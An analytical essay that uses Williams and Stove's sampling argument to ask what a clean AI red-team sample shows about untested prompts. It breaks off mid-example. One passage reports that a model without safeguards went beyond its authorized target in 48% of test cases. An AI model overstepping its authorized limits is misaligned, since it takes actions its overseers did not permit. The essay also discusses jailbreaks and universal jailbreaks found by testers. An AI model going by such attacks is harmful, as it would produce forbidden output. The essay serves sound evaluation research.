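# From a clean red-team sample to untested prompts: Williams and Stove's sampling argument and adversarial inputs

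## What a clean red-team sample is and what people infer from it

Red-teaming is testing an AI system by deliberately looking for inputs that make it fail. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red-team them before release and publish some of the results. Sometimes a model handles all of several thousand test inputs acceptably, and readers take this clean sample as evidence about the inputs nobody tried. This is an inductive inference, from examined cases to unexamined ones, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what justifies such inferences. Donald Williams (1947) and David Stove (1986) held that most large samples resemble the population they come from, and that this is enough to justify the inference. It is harder to say whether their argument still works when testers have chosen the sample to cause failures.

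### Prompts, testers and failures

A prompt is what a user sends to a language model, plus any context, such as earlier turns of the conversation, an attached document, or the developer's standing instructions. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from the document that Anthropic published with its model Claude 2. Anthropic's testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts. For one of those four, only about half of the sampled responses went wrong.

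Both people and programs do red-teaming. People mostly write prompts meant to draw out forbidden output, and some also judge the responses. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), human testers can use judgment to turn a situation into an attack but work with simple interfaces, while automated agents need the method specified in detail and can then work on any interface or model. Large developers use both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, describes more than a month of testing by four outside firms and over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time spent searching automatically for "universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and a universal one works across many different requests without being redesigned for each. The security company Gray Swan,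 which runs public red-teaming competitions, counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

A failure is a response that the tester's scoring rule counts as harmful or forbidden. The rule may be a list of refusal phrases (if none appears, the attack counts as successful), a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, a second language model acting as judge, or a person with written guidelines. These rules can disagree about the same response. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A list of refusal phrases counts that as a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that it could not plausibly harm anyone.

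To see how much this matters, the team applied eight common scoring rules to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two models under the same type of attack. One researcher also labeled every response by hand and found 48 failures, or 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's. The automated rules gave failure rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One widely used classifier missed 21 of the 48 failures, and another missed 35 while flagging 45 responses that the researcher had not labeled as failures. When a judge model graded responses from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade gave 1.3%. The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Still, a sample can be clean under one rule and contain failures under another, so a report of "no failures" means little until the reader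 knows the rule. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

A clean sample is a set of tested prompts that produced no failures under a stated scoring rule. It is always a tiny part of what testers could have tried. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models accept inputs of up to 922,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly twenty tokens long is 100,000 to the twentieth power, or a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too many to list, since changing a name, a language or the order of two requests makes a new prompt. Nobody can be sure beforehand which changes will affect the model's behavior.

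### The running example and three conclusions

Suppose a developer's testers, both people and programs, write 3,000 prompts intended to make a new model fail. They send each prompt once, score the responses by one fixed rule, and find no failures. The developer reports this and releases the model to the public, who send it a billion prompts a day.

A billion prompts a day is a modest figure. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and OpenAI reported more than a billion active users a year later, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At a billion prompts a day, users take about a quarter of a second to send the 3,000 prompts that the testers sent in total. If the model failed on one prompt in a million, and the testers' prompts were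 of the same kind as users' prompts, the testers would almost certainly see no failures, while users would see about a thousand a day.

People might draw any of three conclusions from the clean sample:

- Failures are rare in ordinary use.
- Failures are rare among hostile prompts, the ones people write in order to get harmful output.
- A determined attacker will not find a failure.

These conclusions are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. Ordinary users mostly ask for help with writing or homework, so a model could fail on half of all hostile prompts and still rarely fail overall. A low failure rate on hostile prompts also doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. If the model fails on one hostile prompt in ten thousand, an attacker with a script can send ten thousand in an afternoon and needs only one to work.

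The GPT-5.6 report contains evidence on all three conclusions, and the results differ. For ordinary use, OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. For hostile prompts, it tested the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found, which succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after the company added more defenses. For determined attackers, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. The institute knew more about the defenses than a real attacker would, so its success is weaker evidence of what a real attacker could do. Even so, anyone who had inferred from the 0% result that the models were safe against determined attackers would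 have been wrong about this same family of models.

Developers do invite inferences of this kind. In the launch post for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI cites this result to support its advice that users can delegate tasks to the new model with greater confidence, but the tasks users delegate are not the ones in the test. The research organization FAR.AI worded its own clean result more carefully. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models tested "held against every attack we ran", and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. This leaves open whether an attacker who spent more would find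 one.

Much can depend on which conclusion a reader draws. Kaur observes that regulators have begun to use such evaluations as their main empirical evidence for oversight decisions. Later sections test each of the three conclusions.

### Samples, populations and notation

A sample is the set of cases that somebody has examined, and a population is the larger set they want to know about. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with a medical trial. If 65% of the patients who took a new drug are alive after three years, that is a fact about those patients, but only an estimate of the survival rate for the patients who will take the drug next. The researchers argue that the success rate of a set of attacks is also an estimate, and that its meaning is clear only once the testers have stated what counts as success, which harmful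 goals they have in mind and in what proportions, and what resources the attacker has.

A population of prompts has no membership list, so we can describe it with a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt and so determines how often each kind appears. The deployment distribution, *P*, describes the prompts that users send once the model is public. The test distribution, *Q*, describes the process that produced the tested prompts. *P* and *Q* can differ greatly. According to UNU's summary, about one in ten ChatGPT messages involves tutoring, so tutoring has a probability of about 0.1 under ChatGPT's *P*. Its probability is close to zero under the *Q* of a red team looking for weapons advice.

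The number of tested prompts is *n*, which is 3,000 in the running example. The failure rate, *p*, is the share of prompts from a stated distribution that produce a failure, and shouldn't be confused with the distribution *P*. The distribution has to be stated because a model's failure rate can differ from one distribution to another. If a model fails only on one peculiar kind of prompt, which the testers never thought of and which makes up one in a million of the prompts that users send, then *p* is zero under *Q* and one in a million under *P*. The testers' sample would stay clean however many prompts they drew from *Q*, while users met a thousand failures every day.

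Even *n* needs care, because testers often choose each prompt based on the last response, and a hundred prompts chosen this way are not a hundred independent tests. Kaur treats the whole attempt, or campaign, as the unit. If the 3,000 prompts came from thirty campaigns of a hundred prompts each, she would put *n* at 30.

She also lists three requirements for any inference from a test to deployment. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance, the test prompts must represent the deployment prompts, and good performance must extend beyond the particular wordings in the test. A model that has only learned to refuse certain phrasings may pass without being safe. A bigger *n* helps with the first requirement but does not by itself bring *Q* closer to *P*.

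### Hume's problem and the proportional syllogism

Even if the testers had drawn their prompts perfectly from *P*, they would face the more general problem of how to justify reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In his example, all the bread I have eaten so far has nourished me, so I expect the next loaf to do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, this expectation relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume recognized only two kinds of reasoning that could support that principle. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind found in mathematics, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction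 in a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons me. Reasoning from experience already assumes the principle, so using it here would be circular. Hume concluded that we make such inferences out of custom or habit, and that no argument supports them. An inference from the 3,000 tested prompts to the next user's prompt relies on the same principle.

One possible reply to the argument points to a gap in its first half. Pure reasoning cannot prove that the next loaf will nourish me, but perhaps it can prove that it very probably will, since that claim is compatible with the occasional bad loaf. Williams and Stove made this reply, relying on a form of inference that most people accept without hesitation.

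Take a barrel that holds 100 balls, 99 of them red and one white. Somebody has taken a ball out of the barrel and is holding it in a closed hand. What color is it? Probably red, and if that is all you know, 0.99 is the natural figure for how confident to be. The reasoning has two premises:

- 99 of the 100 balls in the barrel are red.
- This ball came from the barrel.

The conclusion is that this ball is probably red. Philosophers call this inference a proportional or statistical syllogism. It moves from "most Fs are G" and "this is an F" to "this is probably a G". The premises can be true even if the ball is white, so the inference is not a deduction like "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". It does not depend on the future resembling the past, or on balls outside the barrel resembling those inside.

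The inference also depends on what else you know. If you learn that the person looked into the barrel and was hunting for the white ball, both premises are still true, but 0.99 is no longer a sensible degree of confidence. Red-teamers similarly hunt for failures, but in a clean sample they found none, and people disagree about whether the hunting makes that result stronger or weaker evidence.

The syllogism also runs in the wrong direction to solve Hume's problem. It uses known facts about the whole barrel to infer something about a single ball, whereas the developer knows about 3,000 prompts and wants to learn about the population they came from. Williams and Stove avoided this problem by treating each ball as an entire sample. Most of the large samples in this new barrel resemble the population.

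## Williams and Stove: most large samples resemble their population

Donald Williams, who taught philosophy at Harvard from 1939 to 1967, thought Hume's conclusion was harmful as well as wrong. In *The Evils of Inductive Skepticism*, a passage from his book *The Ground of Induction*, Williams (1947) complained that if experience gives us no reason to expect anything, a careful investment is no wiser than a reckless one, and a driver has no reason to turn the wheel at a bend in the road. He even blamed such doubts for liberals' feebleness when dogmatists attack them. The book answers Hume with a result that the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli had worked out by 1713.

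The Australian philosopher David Stove revised the argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Campbell and Franklin defended it in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004), while admitting that few philosophers accept it.

### The barrel of samples

Suppose a barrel holds 100,000 balls, a third each blue, yellow and black, and you take out 1,000. You would be astonished to get 1,000 yellow ones, because far more of the possible samples of 1,000 contain roughly a third of each color than contain a lopsided mixture. Campbell and Franklin say that two sets "match" with respect to a property when roughly the same proportion of each has it. A sample is representative when it matches its population.

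We can imagine a second, much larger barrel that contains every possible handful of 1,000 balls, so that each item in it is a whole sample. Williams called this collection the hyper-population. It is usually enormous. If the population is the billion prompts that users send in one day, the number of different samples of 3,000 prompts has about 17,870 digits. Nobody could list all these samples, but we can still prove that most of them match the population.

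The argument then runs as follows:

1. Most large samples match the population they come from.
2. This is a large sample from that population.
3. So this sample probably matches its population.
4. A certain proportion of this sample has the property.
5. So roughly that proportion of the population probably has it too.

The first three lines are a proportional syllogism, with samples in place of balls.

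### Why most large samples match

A small case makes the first line easier to believe. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* uses the example of 100 balls, 95 white and five black, and calls a sample representative if its proportion of white balls is within five percentage points of the population's. A sample of ten fails only if it includes at least two black balls, and 92.3% of the possible samples of ten pass. A sample of thirty fails only if it includes at least four black balls, and 97.3% pass. A sample of fifty would need six black balls to fail, but there are only five, so every sample of fifty is representative.

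In general, let *p* be the proportion of the population that has the property, and let *n* be the sample size. The proportion varies from sample to sample, but its average over the whole hyper-population is exactly *p*, because every member of the population belongs to equally many samples. We need to know how widely the sample proportions scatter around *p*. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*.

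Among samples of one item, a share *p* have the property and score 1, and the rest score 0. The variance of these scores is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent draws divides the variance by *n*, which gives *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This assumes that each item goes back into the barrel before the next draw. If the sample consists of *n* different items from a population of *N*, the variance is multiplied by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1), which is at most 1, so *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is still an upper limit.

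We don't know *p*, but *p*(1 − *p*) equals 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)², so it never exceeds 1/4. The variance of the sample proportion is therefore at most 1/(4*n*), whatever *p* is.

The last step is Chebyshev's inequality, named after a nineteenth-century Russian mathematician. Choose a tolerance, ε, and suppose that a share *m* of all the samples miss *p* by more than ε. Each of those samples has a squared distance greater than ε². Even if every other sample hit *p* exactly, the average squared distance would be at least *m*ε². But that average is the variance, which is at most 1/(4*n*), and therefore:

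*m* ≤ 1/(4*n*ε²)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Lemmata* gives a bound of the same kind that keeps *p*(1 − *p*) where this one has 1/4.

With 3,000 items and a tolerance of 0.03 (three percentage points), 4*n*ε² is 4 × 3,000 × 0.0009 = 10.8. At most 1/10.8 of samples, or about 9.3%, fail to match, so at least 90.7% match. With 250,000 items and a tolerance of 0.01, 4*n*ε² is 100, and at least 99% match.

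The formula does not include the size of the population, which affects the variance only through the factor (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). This factor is never more than 1 and is very close to 1 whenever the population is much larger than the sample. A sample of 3,000 prompts is therefore almost exactly as likely to resemble a population of a billion as a population of a million. The population must be finite, since otherwise we could not count its samples, but any collection of prompts that people actually send is finite.

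The bound also doesn't depend on the true proportion, *p*, because it allows for the worst case, a population split half and half. Otherwise, Williams would have to know *p*, which is what he wants to find out, before he could trust the sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Cary Williams* (2013), Stove's reply to critics shows how strong the result is. We can fix the sample size and the tolerance in advance without knowing the population's size or composition.

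Stove's own example is a sample of 3,020 ravens, 95% of them black. He holds that the vast majority of such samples match their population to within three percentage points. Other accounts use different numbers. The encyclopedia's entry on Williams uses a hypothetical case in which 35% of penguins are at least seven years old, and well over nine tenths of samples of 2,500 penguins come within two points of that figure. Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, explains the argument with Williams's "myriadic" samples of 10,000, at least 95% of which come within one point of the population's proportion. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* uses samples of 250,000.

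Chebyshev's inequality is too weak to support all of these figures. It makes no assumption about the shape of the scatter, whereas proportions in large samples closely follow the bell-shaped normal curve, which has very few values far from the middle. The normal curve gives a better estimate:

| Example | Sample size | Tolerance | Share said to match | Minimum by Chebyshev | Estimate by normal curve |
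|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove's ravens | 3,020 | 3 points | "vast majority" | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| Penguins, 35% aged seven or more | 2,500 | 2 points | well over 90% | 77% | 96% |
| Millican's account of Williams | 10,000 | 1 point | at least 95% | 75% | 95% |
| *An Argument By Stove* | 250,000 | 1 point | at least 99% | 99% | above 99.99% |

Every row except the penguins assumes the least favorable population, which is split half and half. All the figures are correct. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* says that Stove never proved the 99% figure. However, 250,000 is exactly the sample size at which Chebyshev's inequality reaches 99% for a tolerance of one percentage point.

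### From the sample back to the population

Bernoulli's mathematics starts with a population and describes the samples likely to be drawn from it. Williams noticed that matching is symmetrical. If the sample's proportion is within three points of the population's, then the population's is within three points of the sample's. So if 95% of the ravens in a large sample are black, and the sample probably matches the population, then roughly 95% of all ravens are probably black.

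Several early reviewers suspected that Williams was relying on an unstated "inverse" inference here. The usual inverse method, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, needs a prior probability for each possible population, meaning how likely that population was before anyone looked at the sample. Hume's skeptic will ask where the priors come from. Millican rejects this particular objection, though he thinks Williams's argument fails for other reasons. He says that turning the match around is only arithmetic, and that the substantive inference is the earlier step from "most samples match" to "this sample probably matches".

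Williams considered that move a principle of logic. If all Ms are P, then this M is P, and if no Ms are P, then this M is not P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on induction, the proportional syllogism covers the cases in between. "Probably" here means the degree to which the premises support the conclusion.

Stove found a gap in the argument. By the time we conclude that the sample probably matches its population, we have looked at the sample, and what we saw may bear on whether it matches. Samples scatter more around the true proportion when the population is evenly divided than when it is nearly uniform, since *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at one half. A sample that is half black is therefore somewhat less likely to match than one that is almost all black. Stove responded by limiting his claim to one case, the 3,020 ravens, in which the vast majority of samples match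 even if the population is as unfavorable as it can be. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on induction explains that he thought one such case was enough to refute the view that no induction is ever rational. He did not think all inductive inferences were justified. The difficulty is smaller for a clean sample, since zero failures out of 3,000 suggests a nearly uniform population.

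In 1996 Patrick Maher objected that the priors still matter. If blue is one of a great many possible colors, few populations are likely to be mostly blue, and a mostly blue sample might be a fluke. Scott Campbell, who later co-wrote the 2004 defense, replied in 2001 with the example of a dartboard. The board has 100 spots, and 99 of them are the same color, which could be any of 145 colors. You throw a dart blindfolded and hit a blue spot. Blue was an unlikely color beforehand, but you should now be almost certain that nearly all the other spots are blue.

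Campbell is right about his dartboard, but only because no color was more likely than any other. If you knew that just one board in a million is mostly blue, you would do better to guess that a dart that landed on blue had hit a spot unlike most of its board. A defender of Williams can answer that this knowledge is extra evidence, and that the argument applies only to people who have none. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend heavily on that proviso. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sides with Maher, pointing out that a rule that is right about most samples need not be believable about each particular sample once we have seen what is in it.

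### The no-known-bias condition

Williams limited his conclusion to people with "no further material information". As Campbell and Franklin explain this condition, we may infer that a large sample probably matches its population unless we have more than a negligible reason to think that this sample is unrepresentative or that the method used to draw it tends to produce unrepresentative samples. We can therefore make the inference without knowing that the sample is unbiased.

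If you take your 1,000 balls from the top of the barrel and, before you look at them, somebody reliable tells you that the top layer was mostly blue, you have a reason to expect mostly blue balls. Or suppose a dog fetches you a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. If you know that somebody has trained the dog to avoid red, you can't be confident of getting a red ball. If you know nothing about its training, the bare possibility that it was trained to avoid red should not worry you, since somebody might equally have trained it to avoid white. Even a quite vague reason can lower your confidence. According to Campbell and Franklin, some ground for suspecting a trick is enough.

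Many critics say that we must also know first that the sample was fair. Williams called this demand "extortionate and self-contradictory". If a fair sample means one that matches the population, we would have to know the population's composition already to know that a sample is fair, and then we would not need a sample.

The critics may only mean that we must not know the method to favor certain results. Campbell and Franklin accept that, because it is their own condition. Or the critics may mean that every possible sample must have had an equal chance of selection, which Campbell and Franklin think is too much to ask. Suppose the balls have numbers you can feel with your fingers, and you decide to take number 85. Your method could never have produced any other ball, but if you have no idea what color number 85 is, you should still be 99% confident that it is red.

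They add that random selection still relies on the proportional syllogism. Someone who draws a sample with a randomizing device must still reason that most large samples drawn in this way match their population, that this is one of them, and that it therefore probably matches. They ask why, if that inference is good, it is not equally good without the words "drawn in this way". Their critics reply that only fair drawing connects what is true of most samples with the sample we have.

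Whether the condition is met depends on what the reader knows, so two people can look at the same test result and only one of them may be entitled to generalize from it. Somebody who hears only that a model handled 3,000 prompts without a failure can apply the argument to users' prompts, but somebody who also knows that a red team wrote the prompts has to ask whether that is a reason to think them unrepresentative. This would not trouble Campbell and Franklin, who hold that a probability is always relative to the evidence. But a developer can't make the inference safer by saying less about how its testers worked, because readers who know less meet the condition more easily without the sample being any more likely to resemble what users send.

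### Why the argument is meant to escape Hume's circle

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* points out that Hume never ruled out a proof that some conclusion about the unobserved is merely probable. Williams and Stove tried to supply one. The claim that most large samples match their population is a matter of counting and would remain true if the laws of nature changed tomorrow. If Williams is right, the proportional syllogism belongs to logic. We learn from experience only what the sample contains, which is a fact about cases we have already observed. The argument does not rely on unobserved cases resembling observed ones, and Williams titled one chapter of *The Ground of Induction* "That Induction Presupposes Nothing".

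An argument that relies only on logic and arithmetic should work in every possible world, so a single possible world in which inductive reasoning mostly failed would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams says that his critics have not produced one. A chaotic world is not a counterexample, because people there who observe chaos and expect more of it are right. A world in which a demon makes most of one person's predictions fail is not clearly a counterexample either, since other people's predictions may still succeed. But the demon's victim meets the no-known-bias condition as long as he doesn't suspect the demon, even though most of his predictions fail.

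Marc Lange raised a different challenge in 2011, using the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far could equally be grue. The arithmetic about samples is the same for both words, so it supports "nearly all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "nearly all emeralds are green", and the two predictions conflict after the date. Stove thought his narrower version escaped this problem. He accepted that nobody can tell good inductions from bad ones by their form alone, and added that the same is true of deductions. If he is right, counting samples cannot fully justify an induction, because we also need a way to tell which properties we can safely project from a sample to its population.

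### The running example at its most favorable

In the best case for the developer, the 3,000 clean prompts are a sample of the billion prompts that users send in a day, and nobody has any reason to think the sample is unusual. Each prompt is considered together with the response it gets.

At least 90.7% of samples of this size have a failure rate within three percentage points of the population's. By the proportional syllogism, this sample probably does too. Since its failure rate is zero, the failure rate among users' prompts is probably no higher than 3%.

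Knowing that a model probably fails on no more than 3% of prompts is useful if it might have failed on half of them, but 3% of a billion prompts a day is still 30 million failures. The conclusion is equally compatible with a model that never fails, one that fails a thousand times a day, and one that fails ten million times a day. A clean sample matches all three populations because "matching" only means coming within three percentage points. This tolerance is harmless for ravens, since few people mind whether 95% or 98% of them are black, but nearly all the differences in failure rate that matter to a developer are smaller than three points.

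The developer could address this with a smaller tolerance, but because the formula squares the tolerance, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many prompts. For at least 90% of samples to match, 1/(4*n*ε²) must be no more than 0.1, so *n* must be at least 2.5/ε². A tolerance of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, therefore requires 2.5 million prompts. If none of them produced a failure, the developer could conclude that users would probably see no more than a million failures a day.

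The required sample is this large partly because the bound has to hold for every possible population, including one in which half of all prompts produce failures. A bound designed for samples with zero failures is much tighter. Under the general bound, a tolerance of one in a million would require 2.5 trillion prompts, as many as the model's users send in almost seven years.

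## The objection that the sample must be fairly drawn

All of these bounds come from counting the samples that somebody could draw. They don't cover how people come to draw one sample rather than another, and many critics think this gap ruins the argument. According to *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, reviewers of Stove's book raised some version of this objection more often than any other. If the critics are right, Williams and Stove need an extra premise about how we got our sample, and they may have no way to establish it.

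### Why critics ask for a fair draw

In 1948 Alice Ambrose wrote that Williams needed some assurance that every sample was equally likely to be drawn. Without it, she argued, we can't assume that matching samples are as common among the samples people actually draw as among all possible samples. Frederick Will argued similarly that year that even if nearly all possible samples match, we have no reason to expect a matching one unless something makes the more common kind turn up more often. If a library holds 99 English books for every Russian one, but only the Russian room is unlocked, every visitor who takes a book will leave with a Russian one.

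Campbell and Franklin, who reply to these critics, also quote Marcus Giaquinto's 1987 review of Stove. Giaquinto imagines that a high proportion of ravens are not black, but that they live in very remote places, are hard to spot, and look like some other species. Suppose these ravens are white and make up 60% of all ravens. Nearly all possible samples of 3,000 ravens are then roughly 60% white, but people who watch ravens near towns will keep getting samples that are almost entirely black. Giaquinto accepts that a truly random sample would probably be representative, but he objects that Stove applies the same reasoning to whatever sample we happen to have.

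M. B. Brown, who reviewed Stove in the same year, thought this objection refuted him at once. Stove gives us no grounds for believing that our observations come from a fair procedure, and any evidence for that belief would itself be inductive. To show that birdwatchers don't systematically miss white ravens, for instance, we would have to rely on past searches of remote places and assume that unsearched places are similar, which is the kind of assumption Hume said we could not justify. The defenders therefore can't answer the objection simply by adding a premise that the sample was fairly drawn.

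In *Some Remarks on the Rationality of Induction* (1990), Bipin Indurkhya argues that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's conclusion survives once we state it. Indurkhya's example is a sealed room containing a million balls, each black or white. Somebody inside passes you a ball through a slot. You look at it, hand it back and receive another, and after 3,000 turns you have seen a black ball 95% of the time. Indurkhya thinks any rational person would hesitate to conclude that roughly 95% of the balls in the room are black. The person inside might be handing you the same two balls, one of each color, over and over.

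### How Campbell and Franklin reply

Campbell and Franklin agree that we should hesitate outside the sealed room, but they think this is because the arrangement looks like a trick. If we suspect a trick, we have some reason to think the sample unrepresentative, so the inference already fails the no-known-bias condition. Indurkhya tries to avoid this answer by replacing the person with a machine. Campbell and Franklin reply that a machine handing balls out of a sealed room is still suspicious, and that the sample could also be unrepresentative without any trick. Whoever filled the room may have tipped in the bags of white balls before the bags of black balls, leaving mostly black balls near the slot. We know from experience that people fill containers this way, so we have reason to be cautious.

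They reply to Giaquinto that watching ravens in valleys does not in itself prevent anyone from seeing white ones. If all the white ravens happen to live in the mountains, the birdwatcher has been unlucky, which the "probably" in the conclusion already allows for. They also suspect that the example seems convincing because we already know that birds' colors vary somewhat by region. That knowledge is a reason to be careful, but without it, where a raven lives is no more suspicious than any other fact about it.

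But it is odd to call this bad luck when it happens to everyone who stays in the valleys. The two sides seem to mean different things by "probably". Campbell and Franklin suspect that Ambrose and Will were relying on the frequency theory of probability, on which a probability is how often something happens in the long run. On that theory, "this sample probably matches" means that samples drawn in this way usually match, and Ambrose is right that we need to know something about how the sample was drawn. Campbell and Franklin mean that our evidence strongly supports the claim that the sample matches. Someone who knows nothing about how the sample was drawn has no evidence that it is lopsided, so on their reading the inference is reasonable even if the sampling method is in fact terrible.

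Campbell and Franklin think that if a dog fetches a ball from a barrel of 99 red balls and one white ball, we can expect it to be red even if we don't know how the dog chooses. They dismiss the mere possibility that somebody trained it to avoid red, because training it to avoid another color is just as possible. But these possibilities don't cancel out, because they change the probability of a red ball by different amounts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dog avoids red, a 10% chance that it avoids white, and an 80% chance that it is untrained. Avoiding white raises the probability of a red ball only from 99% to 100%, whereas avoiding red lowers it from 99% to zero. The overall probability of a red ball is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or about 89%. Campbell and Franklin would answer that a bare possibility deserves a probability far below 10%. That is sensible for dogs, but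 it is a judgment about how likely interference is, which we can't get from counting the balls.

Campbell and Franklin also discuss experiments, where scientists do insist on randomizing. To compare two varieties of seed, the statistician Ronald Fisher divided a field into pairs of plots and used a randomizing device to assign the varieties within each pair, because one side of a field may be more fertile than the other. But nobody randomizes for the color of the seed packets, although seeds from blue packets may grow faster. Pollsters spread their samples over many suburbs because they have learned that opinions differ between suburbs, while a chemist who measures the specific gravity of a new substance doesn't need to repeat the measurement in several countries. Campbell and Franklin see randomizing as a remedy for particular suspicions that experience has taught us to have.

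This explains well how experimenters decide what to control for. But Fisher's device also helps guard against unforeseen differences between plots. A developer has more reason than a chemist to worry about such differences, since small changes to a prompt can alter a model's behavior unexpectedly.

### The partitioned urn

Campbell and Franklin's most general argument is that inferences with and without a premise about randomness share one form, since both apply what is true of most members of a class to one of its members. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives an example that challenges this argument. A partition in an urn separates one black ball from 999 white ones, and you know that you are about to take a ball from the black ball's side. You also have excellent reasons to believe that 99.9% of the balls in the urn are white and that the ball you are about to take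 is in the urn. Inferring from these two beliefs that the ball is probably white has the form that Campbell and Franklin defend, but the ball is certain to be black.

They can answer that probability is relative to premises. Given only that 99.9% of the balls are white and that this is one of them, the probability that it is white is 99.9%, and the partition is further evidence that changes the probability. *An Argument By Stove* allows this answer as a claim about how premises support a conclusion. The urn example wouldn't refute a rule meant only for people with no other beliefs, but such a rule would apply to nobody, because people deciding what to believe always know more than those two premises.

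So Campbell and Franklin are right that the two inferences have the same form, but that doesn't show we can rely on them equally. A premise about randomness can protect an inference from things we might know or find out later. For example, if you know that a machine picked a number between 1 and 1,000 and fetched the ball with that number from whichever side it was on, the partition no longer matters.

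*An Argument By Stove* therefore adds the condition that you must have excellent reasons to believe you are equally likely to take any of the balls. If the white balls are numbered 1 to 999 and the black ball is number 1,000, this condition gives each number a probability of 1/1,000. Since 999 of the numbers belong to white balls, the probability of taking a white ball is 999/1,000, as the proportional syllogism requires. The condition fails in the partitioned urn because you know that your ball is number 1,000.

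The numbering has to keep the white balls together. Suppose the balls are numbered, and somebody drew the black ball's number from a hat. The ball on your side of the partition is then equally likely to have any number from 1 to 1,000, but you still know that it is black. Equal chances for each number are useful only if you can use them to work out how likely you are to get each color.

The condition also doesn't require anyone to choose at random. Somebody could fill a tube with 100 white balls in single file, draw a number from 1 to 100 out of a hat, and paint the ball in that position black. If you can then only take the ball at one end, you know exactly which ball you will take, yet you can be 99% confident that it is white. This also answers critics who say that we can't make predictions from a sample because no sample can include future days. We can only observe the earliest days, just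 as you can only take the ball at the end of the tube, but that doesn't undermine the prediction if the unrepresentative samples fell into their places at random.

The condition is weaker than Ambrose's, but we still have to show that it holds. We know about the hat in the tube example, but we have no such knowledge for most samples. *An Argument By Stove* suggests that only the principle of indifference can take the place of that knowledge. The principle gives alternatives equal probabilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them. For example, a philosopher who collects 250,000 birds on a newly discovered planet has no more reason to think that she holds any particular matching sample than any particular lopsided one. She therefore treats all the possible samples as equally likely and concludes that hers probably matches.

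But she imagines an all-powerful demon who has made her sample unrepresentative. She has no evidence for or against the demon, so the same principle seems to give it a probability of one half. Her sample then has at most an even chance of matching. In general, if the demon's probability is *k*, the probability that the sample matches can't exceed 1 − *k*. Even a 2% chance of a demon rules out the 99% confidence that Stove's argument was supposed to give. Nearly everyone would give the demon a far lower probability than that, but the principle of indifference doesn't justify doing so. *An Argument By Stove* presents this as a reason for doubt rather than a refutation, since somebody might still justify one use of the principle over the other.

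### Prior probabilities matter even when the draw is fair

Patrick Maher's *The Hole in the Ground of Induction* (1996) attacks a different step of the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher agrees with Campbell and Franklin that we don't need to know that a sample is random. He objects that prior probabilities still matter once we have seen what is in the sample, and this objection applies even when the draw is fair.

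Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 models fail on 4% of users' prompts and the other 100 never fail. The prior odds that a given model has the 4% failure rate are then 99 to 1. For each model, a tester draws 50 users' prompts at random. As before, a sample matches if its failure rate is within three percentage points of the true one.

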